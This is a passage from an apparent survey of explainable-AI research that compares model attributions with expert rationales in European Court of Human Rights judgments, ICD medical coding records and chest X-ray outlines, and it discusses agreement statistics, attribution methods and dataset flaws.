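Xu and colleagues compared the words the specialists chose with those that integrated gradients ranked highly in six classifiers, all versions of BERT. Three classifiers read only the facts and the list of alleged articles, while the other three also read the text of the article in question. The classifiers' average kappa was about 0.12 with the former case lawyer and between 0.09 and 0.10 with the professor. These values are at most half the specialists' agreement with each other.

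Giving the models the article raised their F1 for predicted violations from about 0.66 to 0.74. Their agreement with the specialists on which words mattered barely changed, with kappa rising by less than 0.005.

The specialists' disagreement with each other does not fully explain the models' low scores, because a model could agree with each specialist more than the specialists agree with each other. Suppose each specialist's marks reflect a shared view of what matters, plus individual differences that are unrelated to those of the other specialists. A model that had learned the shared view perfectly would have a kappa of about √0.24, or 0.49, with each specialist, compared with 0.24 between specialists, because each comparison would involve only one person's individual differences instead of two.

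The attribution method may explain part of the gap. Xu and colleagues used only integrated gradients, and on the BoolQ questions mentioned earlier, the same model's agreement scores varied widely between methods.

### Using the court's own references

The judgments also record expert reasoning, because judges often refer back to numbered paragraphs of the facts when they apply the law. *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh, 2024) used these references as the expert rationales. A text search can find them, so they are available for 2,770 cases, compared with the 50 that Chalkidis and colleagues' expert marked.

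The references come from the judges who decided the case, an advantage no outside expert has. But they are noisy, because judges may cite a paragraph only for background or rely on one without citing it.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues used LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal texts. For each article, the model predicted one of three outcomes: the applicant alleged no violation, the court found the alleged violation, or the court rejected the allegation. It was much better at recognising which articles a case might involve than at predicting when a complaint would fail. Its F1 was 0.96 for articles with no alleged violation and 0.78 for violations the court found, but only 0.17 for rejected allegations. Of the 842 rejected allegations in the test set, it classified 87 correctly, 580 as not alleged, and 175 as violations.

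To find the paragraphs that influenced these predictions, Staliūnaitė and colleagues added up the integrated gradients for the words in each paragraph. They also used contrastive explanations, which mask a paragraph and measure how far this moves the model from one label towards another, such as from "violated" to "rejected". They then calculated rank correlations between the paragraphs' scores and the court's references.

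The absolute correlations ranged from 0.003 to 0.094. The highest, for contrastive explanations of rejected allegations, was not statistically significant. Random scores gave 0.045 for the same group. When the method contrasted violations specifically with rejected allegations, the correlations were about −0.06.

Even a perfect ranking could not have reached 1, because the court either cites a paragraph or does not, while the attribution methods give each one its own rank. If the court cites a share p of the paragraphs, the highest possible Spearman correlation, one of the two measures used, is

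maximum correlation = √(3p(1 − p))

With one paragraph in ten cited, this is 0.52. A correlation of 0.094 would still be very low.

One custody dispute shows that the method can find relevant facts without explaining the prediction. The father alleged breaches of Articles 6 and 8, and the model correctly predicted that the court would reject the Article 6 complaint. The most influential paragraph said that a court had dismissed the father's request because he had not submitted the required documents. The judges cited this paragraph too, and it helps explain why the proceedings could count as fair. But the second most influential paragraph described the mother's refusal to cooperate with supervised visits, which Staliūnaitė and colleagues see as support for the father's complaint. Lawyers also weigh facts on both sides, so this isn't necessarily a mistake, but the ranking doesn't show why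 the model predicted that the complaint would fail.

### Erasing legal concepts from the model

Attribution scores for paragraphs cannot show whether a model uses a concept such as the presumption of innocence. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested this with concept erasure, which changes the model's internal representation of a case, a list of numbers from which its final layer predicts the outcome. The test has three steps:

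1. Train a simple linear classifier to detect the concept from these numbers, using cases that people have annotated for it.
2. Change the numbers so that a linear classifier can no longer detect the concept.
3. Predict the outcome from the changed numbers and compare the accuracy with that of the original model.

If the model relied on a concept, erasing that concept should make its predictions worse. The researchers tested this with 20 concepts from fair-trial cases, such as equal treatment of the parties and a reasonable length of proceedings, and with seven types of legal argument from another set of cases. Erasure made little difference to the predictions and sometimes improved them slightly.

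The largest drop in F1 the researchers report is 0.26, from 0.39 to 0.13, which they describe as statistically insignificant. This drop probably results from comparing different cases, because the score before erasure appears to come from the fair-trial cases and the score after erasure comes from the other set. Within the fair-trial test cases, the largest drop was 0.16, for violations, after the researchers erased the concept of fairly examining witnesses.

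The tests could show little about 11 of the 20 fair-trial concepts. For these, the linear classifier had an F1 of 0 on the test cases even before erasure, so there was no detectable signal to remove. The model may not have represented those concepts, or there may have been too few annotated cases to train the classifier.

The results are more informative for concepts that the classifier could detect. Erasing "reasonable time" lowered the detector's F1 from 0.63 to 0, but barely changed the F1 for predicted violations (0.35 to 0.36) or rejected allegations (0.39 to 0.37). The model evidently did not need a linear signal for that concept in its final layer, though it could still have used related information that the erasure left in place.

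### Asking a lawyer to judge the model's reasons

None of these studies included a lawyer's assessment of whether the extracted reasons made sense. *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques for explaining ECtHR case outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) included one for ten cases.

They first built a new dataset because they found many wrong labels in earlier ones. The court rejects most applications as inadmissible without deciding whether a violation occurred, and some datasets had counted such cases as non-violations. Other cases labelled as non-violations had ended with an award to the applicant. In a dataset that Chalkidis and two co-authors released in 2019, only 1,143 of the 5,263 supposed non-violations were genuine. A classifier trained on these labels could score well by recognising inadmissible applications, which would not help a lawyer assess the merits.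 The problem was much smaller in the 2021 dataset, where 1,005 of 1,045 were genuine.

The new dataset contains 1,573 cases without a violation. Namazov and colleagues matched them with the same number of cases in which the court found a violation, and trained LEGAL-BERT to tell the two groups apart. The model's F1 score was 0.77 overall, 0.76 for cases under Article 6 (the right to a fair trial) and 0.83 for cases under Article 8. Namazov and colleagues suggest that violations are harder to detect in fair-trial cases because of their procedural complexity.

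Two methods extracted the model's reasons. MaRC (Masked Rationale Creation) searches for text that preserves the prediction by itself and whose removal changes it, favouring short selections and neighbouring words. ISR (Instance-Specific Rationale Extraction) applies several attribution methods to each case, including attention, LIME and integrated gradients, and keeps the passages whose masking changes the prediction most.

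Namazov and colleagues scored the selections with the normalised measures described earlier, where higher is better. They also tested how accurately the model predicted the court's decision from the selected text alone:

| Selection method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1 from selected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
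| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

MaRC had by far the best scores on the two faithfulness measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but it searches directly for text with those properties. ISR also searches for text whose removal affects the prediction, and it clearly beat random selection only on comprehensiveness. Attention was no better than random selection on either measure, yet the model could predict the court's decision from the text attention selected almost as well as from the whole case. The faithfulness scores measure the model's confidence in its own prediction, while F1 measures agreement with the court, so they can rank methods differently.

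### What the second lawyer accepted

For the comparison with lawyers, Namazov and colleagues chose five cases with a violation of Article 6 and five with a violation of Article 8. Expert A read the facts without the court's conclusion and marked the text that supported a violation. Expert B then read the text selected by Expert A, MaRC and ISR, without the rest of the case, which made 30 selections in total. For each one, Expert B answered two questions:

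- **Support:** does the text, taken together, support the conclusion that a violation occurred?
- **Sufficiency:** does it contain more or less everything needed to reach that conclusion?

A team of four legal experts had developed the guidelines on twelve other decisions. Support was meant to be the easier test, since a text can support a conclusion without being enough to establish it. In practice, Expert B gave the same answer to both questions every time:

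| Source of the selected text | Passed both tests | Failed both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 8 | 2 |
| MaRC | 3 | 7 |
| ISR | 1 | 9 |

Expert B's verdicts on Expert A and MaRC differed in five cases, and Expert A's selection passed in all five. If each source were equally likely to do better in such a case, a result this one-sided would occur about 6% of the time. For ISR, the verdicts differed in seven cases, all in Expert A's favour, which would occur less than 2% of the time. Even with only ten cases, this is fairly good evidence that Expert B preferred Expert A's selections.

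Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts. But Expert B judged the extracted text, which could be inadequate for several reasons even if the model had relied on sensible facts.

### Did the model fail, or the extraction?

The extracted text was often unreadable. It included nouns without verbs, stray dates, lists of numbers and pieces of sentences such as "stated that, based". Sometimes a selection stopped just before the key legal term. Expert B described the fragments ISR extracted from *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat, as random words. Expert B had to judge the text largely as extracted, so a relevant sentence could fail the test because its ending was missing.

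MaRC selected more text than Expert A, but its passages were shorter on average and less often formed complete thoughts. Across the ten cases, MaRC selected 5,183 words and word fragments in 168 pieces, while Expert A selected 3,959 in 91 pieces. Expert A usually chose whole paragraphs or long, unbroken parts of them, which also preserved the order of events. That order matters especially in fair-trial cases, where the complaint may be that the proceedings took too long.

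Fragmented selections can obscure partial agreement with an expert, as in *Vassallo v. Hungary*, where a father tried to have his children returned from Hungary to Spain. Expert A marked a passage that explains how the mother stayed in Hungary with the children, how the father applied for their return and how the courts ordered it. MaRC selected parts of the same sentences, but one piece breaks off at "filed an application for the return of". MaRC had found some of the facts the lawyer considered important, but in a form that was much harder to use.

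A better test would extend each fragment to the full sentence or paragraph and ask Expert B again. If the longer text passed, the fragments probably failed because of their format. But the added words might persuade Expert B even if they had not influenced the model, so Expert B would also need to judge randomly chosen paragraphs of the same length. The guidelines included a test in which the expert read the whole decision before judging the selected text. Namazov and colleagues left this test out of the main analysis because they found it added too little information.

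Unreadable fragments are unlikely to explain the whole gap between models and lawyers. Staliūnaitė and colleagues compared whole paragraphs and still found almost no relation to the court's references. Xu and colleagues' kappa was also low, and it does not depend on whether the selected words form readable sentences. But both results depend on attribution methods that may misrepresent the model, so they do not settle the question either.

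Expert A also had an easier task than the model, which had to predict the outcome. Expert A did not read the court's conclusion, but the instruction to mark support for a violation revealed it. MaRC and ISR then looked for text that affected the model's prediction, whether or not it would help a reader justify a violation. If the model wrongly predicted "no violation" in one of the ten cases, a faithful extraction could contain facts that favoured the state, and Expert B would be right to say that they did not support a violation. Xu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having their specialists predict the outcome themselves.

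The ten cases all ended in a violation, so they provide no evidence about the reasons behind predictions of "no violation". They also reflect the judgment of Expert B alone. Another lawyer might have accepted different selections, since Xu and colleagues' specialists often disagreed about which words were important. A larger study would be expensive, as this one cost thousands of euros in expert time.

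### Can language models replace the second lawyer?

Because of this cost, Namazov and colleagues tested large language models as judges. The models read the same selections and answered the same questions as Expert B. In some tests, they also received four other selections on the same article, with Expert B's verdicts.

A Llama model that saw no examples had the highest agreement with Expert B of any language model, with a kappa of 0.29 on the sufficiency question (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.57). The interval is wide because the study had only 30 selections, so the true agreement could be anywhere from chance level to moderately high.

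Percentage agreement would be misleading here. The Llama model matched Expert B's sufficiency verdict on 21 of the 30 selections, or 70%, but it called 27 of the 30 insufficient, including seven of Expert A's. Rejecting every selection without reading it would have matched Expert B on 18. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, which is why Llama's was so low.

Some answers were also inconsistent. SaulLM, a language model trained for legal work, called two of MaRC's selections sufficient to establish a violation but decided that they did not support one. Expert B never gave this combination of answers. The models did better when the text was plainly incoherent, and they agreed with Expert B that ISR's fragments from *Malayevy v. Russia* were insufficient. Recognising incoherent text requires much less legal knowledge than deciding whether readable facts establish a violation.

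Namazov and colleagues used only models with publicly available weights so that others could reproduce the results. Some had just seven or eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest language models of late 2026. It is also unclear how good a kappa of 0.29 is for this task without a second lawyer's judgments of the same 30 selections.

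## Medical coding: comparing models with professional coders

After a hospital stay, a medical coder reads the patient's record and assigns standard codes for the diagnoses and procedures. Most countries use the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In its tenth edition, ICD-10, the code I10 stands for ordinary high blood pressure, or hypertension. The American version has about 69,000 diagnosis codes and 82,000 procedure codes. Hospitals use the codes for statistics and billing, and a patient's codes help determine how much the hospital is paid.

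Classifiers can suggest codes from the text of a record by calculating a separate probability for each code. A typical record needs more than ten codes. *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) explains that coding software must also show the text that justifies each billing code. Otherwise, a coder would have to search through thousands of words to check a suggestion.

Coding rules also limit what counts as evidence. A diagnosis must come from a document that an authorised provider wrote after seeing the patient, which excludes nursing notes. A procedure code requires a procedure or operative note. A coder would therefore have to reject a model's reason if it relied on a statement in a nursing note, even if the statement was true.

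### The evidence that coders marked

For years, researchers had no public record of coders' evidence to compare models with. In 2018, Mullenbach and colleagues asked a physician to judge how informative the snippets extracted by models were. In 2022, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze used an approximation of expert ratings instead.

MDACE was the first public dataset in which professional coders marked the evidence for their codes. It covers 302 stays from MIMIC-III, a large collection of anonymised intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Cheng and colleagues hired two teams of two coders. One team coded all 302 stays as a hospital would and marked sufficient evidence, meaning enough to support each code. Coders normally work this way, ignoring equally good evidence elsewhere to save time. The other team coded for the fees that doctors charge and marked all the evidence, which took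 so long that the team finished only 52 stays.

The hospital team marked 13 spans per stay for 11 codes, while the other team marked 107 spans for 31 codes. A span is an unbroken stretch of text, here about two words long on average. Later studies of attribution methods mostly use the hospital team's marks in discharge summaries, the reports that doctors write at the end of a stay.

Before the main work, the two coders in each team annotated the same three stays separately. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for the hospital team and 0.24 for the other team. Some coders had marked the same evidence in different places, and some had left out optional codes, such as those for symptoms. One coder also lacked experience. The coders then reviewed each other's work, a supervisor settled the remaining disagreements, and alpha rose to 0.97 and 0.96. These higher figures measure agreement after discussion,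 so they are not a human baseline for a model, which cannot discuss its choices. The hospital team's initial 0.53 is closer to a human baseline, although it comes from only three stays.

### Exact and position-independent scores

A discharge summary may mention hypertension in the medical history, the account of the stay, and the list of diagnoses. If the coder marked the first mention and the model picks the last, an exact comparison gives a token F1 of 0. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report position-independent scores, which compare only the wording, so the F1 in this example would be 1.

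They also calculate both versions for whole spans. If the coder marked "peptic ulcer disease" and the model picks only "peptic", the token F1 is 0.5 but the span score is 0.

Cheng and colleagues tested a convolutional network that has separate attention weights for each code. They trained it once on the codes alone and once with an added penalty for attention that departed from the coders' marks, much like the penalty in the tweet study. These are the F1 scores on discharge summaries:

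| Training | Tokens, exact | Tokens, any position | Spans, exact | Spans, any position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes only | 0.362 | 0.477 | 0.253 | 0.349 |
| Codes and coders' evidence | 0.430 | 0.568 | 0.278 | 0.392 |

Ignoring position raised token precision from 0.40 to 0.67 for the network trained on codes alone, so many of its apparent errors were probably the right words in another place. But the position-independent score can also be too high, because "hr" in "every 4 hr" would count as a match for "hr" meaning heart rate.

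The low span scores come mainly from longer phrases. In a sample of 50 outputs, the network trained on evidence found 30 of the 33 single-word spans exactly but only 3 of the 17 longer ones. The coders were not always consistent about length, and sometimes marked just "effusions" where Cheng and colleagues considered "bilateral pleural effusions" correct.

### Training a model to ignore irrelevant words

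Marking evidence is expensive, and each new edition of the codes requires new marks. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024) tried to reach the same level of agreement without training on coders' evidence. They used a transformer pretrained on medical articles and clinical notes, with a final layer that calculates separate attention weights for each code.

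Edin and colleagues first tried to make the model depend less on irrelevant words. For example, a model might learn to raise the probability of hypertension slightly whenever "daily" appears, because many patients take blood pressure tablets daily. The word is weak evidence, and no coder would mark it. They tried three kinds of adversarial robustness training, which is meant to remove such associations by teaching a model to keep its predictions when the input changes in ways that should not matter.

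Input gradient regularisation adds a penalty to the quantity that training reduces:

total loss = classification loss + λ · ‖gradient of the classification loss with respect to the input‖

The gradient is large when small changes to the words' numerical representations would affect the loss a lot. The penalty therefore encourages the model to be insensitive to most of the text, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

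Projected gradient descent searches for the small change to those representations that worsens the prediction most. The model then trains on both the original record and the altered one.

Token masking starts with two copies of a trained model, a teacher that stays fixed and a student that continues to learn. For each batch of records, the method looks for a small part of the input that is enough for the student to make nearly the same predictions, and masks the rest, about 90%. The student then learns to keep its predictions on full records close to the teacher's, and to predict the same codes from the masked records, without the word "daily" if it is masked.

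None of the three made the model noticeably better or worse at predicting codes. It is less clear whether they changed the words it relied on. Edin and colleagues expected the trained models to use fewer irrelevant words, which should have concentrated the attribution scores on fewer words. This concentration barely changed, but they consider the test inconclusive because other changes could have cancelled out the effect. Agreement with coders rose slightly. After token masking, token F1 rose from 0.319 to 0.334 with integrated gradients and from 0.312 to 0.322 with a related method, DeepLIFT. These gains are smaller than the typical variation between training runs.

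### Combining attention with gradients

The choice of attribution method made a much larger difference. Most earlier work on medical coding had used attention. A transformer mixes information between positions, so it may store the fact that the patient has hypertension at a nearby comma, and the final layer then gives that comma a large weight.

Edin and colleagues found signs of this. Punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits made up 32.2% of the test records but only 5.8% of the coders' evidence. Agreement with the coders was lower when more of these tokens were among the five with the most attention. The results also varied a lot between training runs, perhaps because nothing in the training determines where the network stores such information.

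Methods that follow gradients back to the original words gave less weight to punctuation, but they agreed with coders less often overall. Edin and colleagues noticed that the two kinds of method rarely made the same mistakes. Their new method, AttInGrad, multiplies the scores:

AttInGrad score of token i = a(i) · ‖x(i) ⊙ g(i)‖

Here a(i) is the attention that the code gives to token i, x(i) is the list of numbers that represents the token, and g(i) is the gradient of the code's score with respect to those numbers. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and the bars give the length of the result, the square root of the sum of its squares. A token needs a high score from both methods to rank near the top, as in this made-up example for the hypertension code:

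| Token | Attention | Gradient score | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| hypertension | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| comma | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.023 |
| daily | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.012 |

Attention alone ranks the comma first and the gradient score ranks "daily" first, but their product ranks "hypertension" first.

About half of AttInGrad's advantage over attention comes from filtering out punctuation. When Edin and colleagues set the scores of all punctuation tokens to zero, F1 rose from 0.365 to 0.402 for attention and from 0.415 to 0.424 for AttInGrad. The gap shrank from 0.050 to 0.022.

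Edin and colleagues also tried LIME and SHAP on one trained model. Each took about 45 minutes per record on a powerful graphics processor, and neither matched the coders as closely as AttInGrad did.

### Agreement without training on evidence

The table shows the main results on the 61 test records, averaged over ten training runs. Edin and colleagues masked up to 100 of the highest-ranked tokens to measure comprehensiveness, and everything else to measure sufficiency. Both scores are the average fall in confidence as a share of the original confidence, so a good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

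| Training | Attribution method | Token F1 | No evidence shown | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes only | Attention | 0.366 | 21.1% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Codes only | AttInGrad | 0.415 | 3.0% | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Token masking | AttInGrad | 0.419 | 2.8% | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Coders' evidence | Attention | 0.422 | 13.5% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Coders' evidence | AttInGrad | 0.430 | 1.2% | 0.86 | 0.34 |

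Random scores had an F1 of 0.004, so all of these scores are far above chance. Token masking with AttInGrad agreed with the coders about as well as attention did in the model trained on their evidence (0.419 against 0.422), and it left far fewer codes without any evidence. Almost all of the improvement came from AttInGrad, since token masking added only 0.004 in this test and 0.007 in a larger one with 242 records.

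The model trained on coders' evidence may not have been very hard to match. Its agreement with coders rose only when the researchers used attention to extract its reasons. With gradient methods, it scored about the same as the model trained on codes alone, for example 0.322 against 0.319 with integrated gradients. Ferreira and colleagues found the same pattern in film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that training on evidence mainly corrected the faults of attention as an explanation and did little to change the model's reasons.

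Token masking had less than half the sufficiency score of the model trained on evidence, and lower is better. Part of this difference could come from training the student on records that were mostly masked. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the model with input gradient regularisation was not trained on masked records and scored 0.17 with AttInGrad. The safest comparison is between AttInGrad and attention on the same model, where AttInGrad was better on both measures of faithfulness.

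These scores cover all the codes the coders assigned, including those the model missed. With token masking and AttInGrad, F1 was 0.443 for codes the model found and 0.364 for codes it missed. The scores leave out codes the model wrongly suggested, because the coders marked no evidence for them. A coder at work would see the model's wrong suggestions but not the codes it missed. Edin and colleagues warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation could persuade a coder to accept a wrong code, but agreement with marked evidence cannot measure that danger. The rationale rank also left out false alarms.

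### What the mismatches contain

An F1 of 0.42 could mean that a model finds part of the evidence for every code or all of it for some codes and none for the rest. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, examined this with two of Edin and colleagues' trained models, the best one trained on coders' evidence and the best one trained without it. Both used AttInGrad. Beckh and colleagues sorted 586 test cases into five groups:

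- **Exact match:** the model selected exactly the tokens that the coder marked.
- **Proximate match:** the model found at least one token of every marked span, and any extra tokens were within ten tokens of the evidence.
- **Partial match:** there was some overlap, but the model missed a span or selected something further away.
- **No match:** none of the selected tokens were in the marked evidence.
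- **Empty:** the model selected nothing.

The model trained on evidence found at least one correct token in about 80% of cases, though exact matches were much rarer. One correct word is often enough for a coder who wants to know where to look. The two models' results fell into the same group in 74% of cases. The model trained on evidence had more exact matches and fewer cases with no match than the other model.

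Even when the words a model selected didn't match those the coders marked, the selection was often reasonable. Two of the researchers compared the words in these cases by hand and found that they meant the same in 46% of cases for the model trained on evidence and 53% for the other model, probably because the text usually mentioned the same condition twice. These figures are rough because the two researchers had only basic medical knowledge and looked at the words without their context.

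Other mismatches raise the question of what should count as a reason. The models sometimes selected a drug together with the disease, such as "acyclovir" with "shingles". Mention of the drug makes the diagnosis more likely, but doctors can prescribe one drug for several conditions. A treatment also does not explain the diagnosis that led to it. In another case, a model selected "anxiety" as well as "depression" for a depressive disorder. The two often occur together, but anxiety is not evidence for the depression code.

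Beckh and colleagues also point out that the model trained "without" coders' evidence still depended on it, because Edin and colleagues had used coders' marks to choose the cutoff above which a token counts as selected. A hospital with no marked records would have to choose the cutoff some other way.

### How much evidence repeats the code's description

If coders mostly marked the words in a code's official description, a simple text search could find much of the evidence, and high agreement would be less impressive. For each code, Beckh and colleagues calculated the share of the description's words that appeared in the marked evidence. They first reduced words to their basic forms so that "snoring" would match "snore".

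For most codes, the overlap was close to zero. For a smaller group, including snoring and pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart), the overlap was strong. Simple rules might be enough for these codes.

Evidence for the other codes could be easy to recognize despite the low overlap. Coders marked evidence for hypertension 133 times, but it took only eight different forms. One was the abbreviation "HTN", which shares no words with the description "Essential (primary) hypertension" but is just as easy to look up in a list. A history of smoking was harder to recognize because its 20 pieces of evidence took 19 different forms, including "former smoker" and "the distant past". The second phrase comes from a sentence about smoking and would not justify the code by itself. A model that selected the part of that sentence containing "smoked" would have scored zero, even though that part is better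 evidence for the code.

### Valid evidence that counts as an error

Because MDACE's hospital coders stopped once they had enough evidence, a model can lose points for finding more. If a record mentions hypertension four times, the coder marks one and the model selects all four, precision is 0.25 and the exact token F1 is 0.40. Beckh and colleagues often saw the models select repeated mentions like this. The position-independent score would be 1 in this example, but it only helps when the mentions have the same wording.

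*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the wording differs. As evidence for the code for long-term use of drugs that prevent blood clots, an MDACE coder had marked only "plavix 75mg". The same record also listed aspirin and clopidogrel, which is another name for Plavix. A model that selected "clopidogrel" would have been wrong by either score.

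Li and colleagues built a new dataset with fuller evidence. It contains 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. Each summary has an average of 35.9 marked spans, compared with 14.1 per document in MDACE, or about 2.4 spans per code instead of 1.2. The spans are also longer, 5.4 tokens compared with 2.1, because they include phrases and whole sentences.

The annotators also started from the codes already in the database. The MDACE coders assigned codes from scratch, and their hospital team confirmed only 45% of the original ones, partly because many operative notes were missing. This affects any model trained on the original codes. When Li and colleagues tested such a model on the same stays, 78% of its top eight suggestions matched the original codes, but only 55% matched MDACE's.

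The new dataset's annotators had medical degrees but were not professional coders, and some of their marks are doubtful. For example, they marked aspirin and Plavix as evidence for the code for long-term use of anticoagulants, but both are antiplatelet drugs and belong under other codes. A professional coder would probably have rejected these marks.

The dataset may also be incomplete. It consists of one annotator's marks on all 150 documents. A second annotator marked evidence for some of the codes in 13 of them, and the average token F1 between the two was 0.53. The second annotator marked about 80% of the words the first did, but the first marked only 44% of the words the second did. The first apparently left out much that the second considered evidence.

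Asking coders for all the evidence does not completely solve this either. Beckh and colleagues compared the two MDACE teams on 331 codes that both assigned to the same documents. The sufficient evidence should have been contained in the complete evidence, but it was a strict subset for only 55 codes. This count may leave out codes for which both teams marked the same text. Still, it suggests that the teams often chose different passages, and that a model could find valid evidence missing from both sets.

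### Evidence from a separate language model

Li and colleagues used their dataset to compare three sources of evidence. The first was attention in PLM-ICD, a transformer that predicts codes. The second was entity matching, which used an existing set of medical terms that people had marked in the same records and linked to standard concepts. The researchers converted these concepts to ICD codes. The third was large language models, including Google's Gemini 2-Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3. These are the token F1 scores on the 64 documents for which all three were available:

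| Source of evidence | Exact | Any position |
|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, attention | 0.043 | 0.088 |
| Entity matching | 0.063 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.278 | 0.350 |
| Gemini 2-Flash | 0.301 | 0.373 |

The comparison is unfair to attention because Li and colleagues took the 200 tokens with the most attention for each code, while the annotators had marked only about 13 per code. Even if PLM-ICD's selection had included every marked token, its exact F1 could not have exceeded about 0.13. In a separate test on the 50 most common codes, they took 50 tokens. A perfect selection of that length could have reached an F1 of about 0.29, but PLM-ICD scored 0.081, compared with 0.294 for Gemini. The long selections therefore explain only part of the gap. Attention in a similar model had reached an F1 of 0.366 on MDACE, with a cutoff chosen to maximise F1.

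Entity matching also did better than its score suggests. For instance, it linked the word "fall" to a code for repeated falls, while the hospital had used a code for slipping or tripping. The word was good evidence but counted as an error because the codes differed.

Gemini had one important advantage over PLM-ICD, which had to work out which codes applied. Li and colleagues gave Gemini the record, the correct code and the code's description, and asked it to list the related passages.

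Gemini had no access to PLM-ICD's predictions or internal calculations, so its evidence can show that a record supports a code, but not why PLM-ICD chose that code. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added examples of the annotators' marks from five records to Gemini's instructions. PLM-ICD did not change, but Gemini's agreement with the annotators on hypertension rose from a position-independent F1 of 0.322 to 0.664, mostly because Gemini selected fewer extra words.

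This may not matter to a coder who only needs to justify a bill, because the coder can read the passage and decide whether it supports the code, regardless of how it was found. It matters more to someone who wants to know when the coding model will fail. For example, a model might assign the hypertension code to every patient who takes amlodipine, a blood pressure drug that doctors also prescribe for angina. In most of these records, Gemini would find "HTN" and the coder would rightly approve the code, so the evidence would look excellent. But the model would also assign the code to patients who take amlodipine for angina and don't have hypertension.

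Even then, Gemini might not expose the error. Li and colleagues asked it for passages related to the code and did not mention that there might be none. Gemini could respond to a wrong code by listing the amlodipine or a single high blood pressure reading. Giving it codes that coders had rejected would show how often this happens, but Li and colleagues tested it only with codes from the database.

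To check whether the coding model relies on Gemini's evidence, researchers could also mask the passages Gemini selected and run the model again. If the model's confidence in the code barely changed, it must have had other support, either from a mention that Gemini missed or from something a coder would not accept. Li and colleagues ran such tests for attention but not for Gemini's evidence.

They tried to bring the two closer by training coding models on Gemini's evidence. Using this evidence as a target for PLM-ICD's attention had little effect. The position-independent F1 rose from 0.122 to 0.132, and coding accuracy stayed about the same.

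Li and colleagues saw a larger change when they trained a tagger to label the words in a record directly with codes, so that a record receives a code only if the tagger has found words for it. The tagger's words had a position-independent F1 of 0.270, against 0.120 for attention in a PLM-ICD model trained for comparison. The F1 for the codes themselves was almost the same when every prediction counted equally (0.678 against 0.682), but it fell from 0.611 to 0.535 when every code counted equally, so the tagger did worse on the less common codes. Unlike Gemini's highlighted words, the tagger's determine the code. The surrounding text can still influence which words the tagger labels, so a label on "HTN" might also depend on the mention of amlodipine in the next line.

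## Chest X-rays: comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

A heat map shows which parts of an X-ray influenced a classifier, and researchers can lay it over a radiologist's outline of the diseased area. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) did this in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They also measured how well a second group of radiologists matched the first, as a human baseline for the heat maps. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use the same outlines, released as CheXlocalize.

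### Two groups of radiologists

The X-rays come from CheXpert, a Stanford collection of 224,316 images. Saporta and colleagues trained classifiers on labels for whole images, such as "pleural effusion", without outlines. The test set has 668 X-rays from 500 patients and covers ten findings, including support devices such as pacemakers and tubes.

Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference outlines. Three others, with 9 to 18 years, followed the same instructions to produce the human baseline. Both groups knew which findings were present and only had to locate them. To keep the comparison fair, the main results include a heat map only if the classifier had also detected the finding. The main results therefore leave out false alarms, as the rationale rank for tweets does.

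Saporta and colleagues tested seven saliency methods. They ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on each of three network architectures, and the other four methods only on DenseNet121. Grad-CAM with DenseNet121 generally did best, so they compared that combination with the radiologists.

### From heat map to region

The last layers of such a network contain a stack of small grids. Each grid A(k) records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by α(k), the average gradient of the finding's score with respect to that grid's values, and adds them up:

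heat map = max(0, sum over k of α(k) · A(k))

The result here was a grid of 14 by 14 cells, stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square about 140 pixels across.

Saporta and colleagues turned each heat map into a region using Otsu's method, which picks the cutoff that best separates the pixels into a bright group and a dark group. They then averaged the IoU between the bright region and the reference outline over the images. The results did not differ significantly when they used a cutoff tuned on separate images.

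Their second measure, the hit rate, is the share of cases in which the hottest point of the map falls inside the reference outline, so it needs no cutoff. For the human baseline, the three radiologists marked the one point they considered most representative of the finding.

### Worse than radiologists on most findings

The heat maps' mean IoU was 24.0% lower than the radiologists', and their hit rate was 29.4% lower. Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, list the hit rates for nine of the findings and add the rate expected from picking a random cell in an 8-by-8 grid:

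| Finding | Radiologists | Heat maps | Random cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 100.0% | 39.2% | 7.5% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 97.2% | 90.3% | 16.0% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widened centre of the chest) | 95.7% | 81.8% | 20.2% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 87.0% | 50.1% | 9.5% |
| Lung lesion | 85.0% | 29.0% | 8.9% |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 76.9% | 74.6% | 18.1% |
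| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 71.8% | 50.7% | 8.6% |
| Airspace opacity | 55.9% | 49.8% | 8.6% |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 51.0% | 73.8% | 10.4% |

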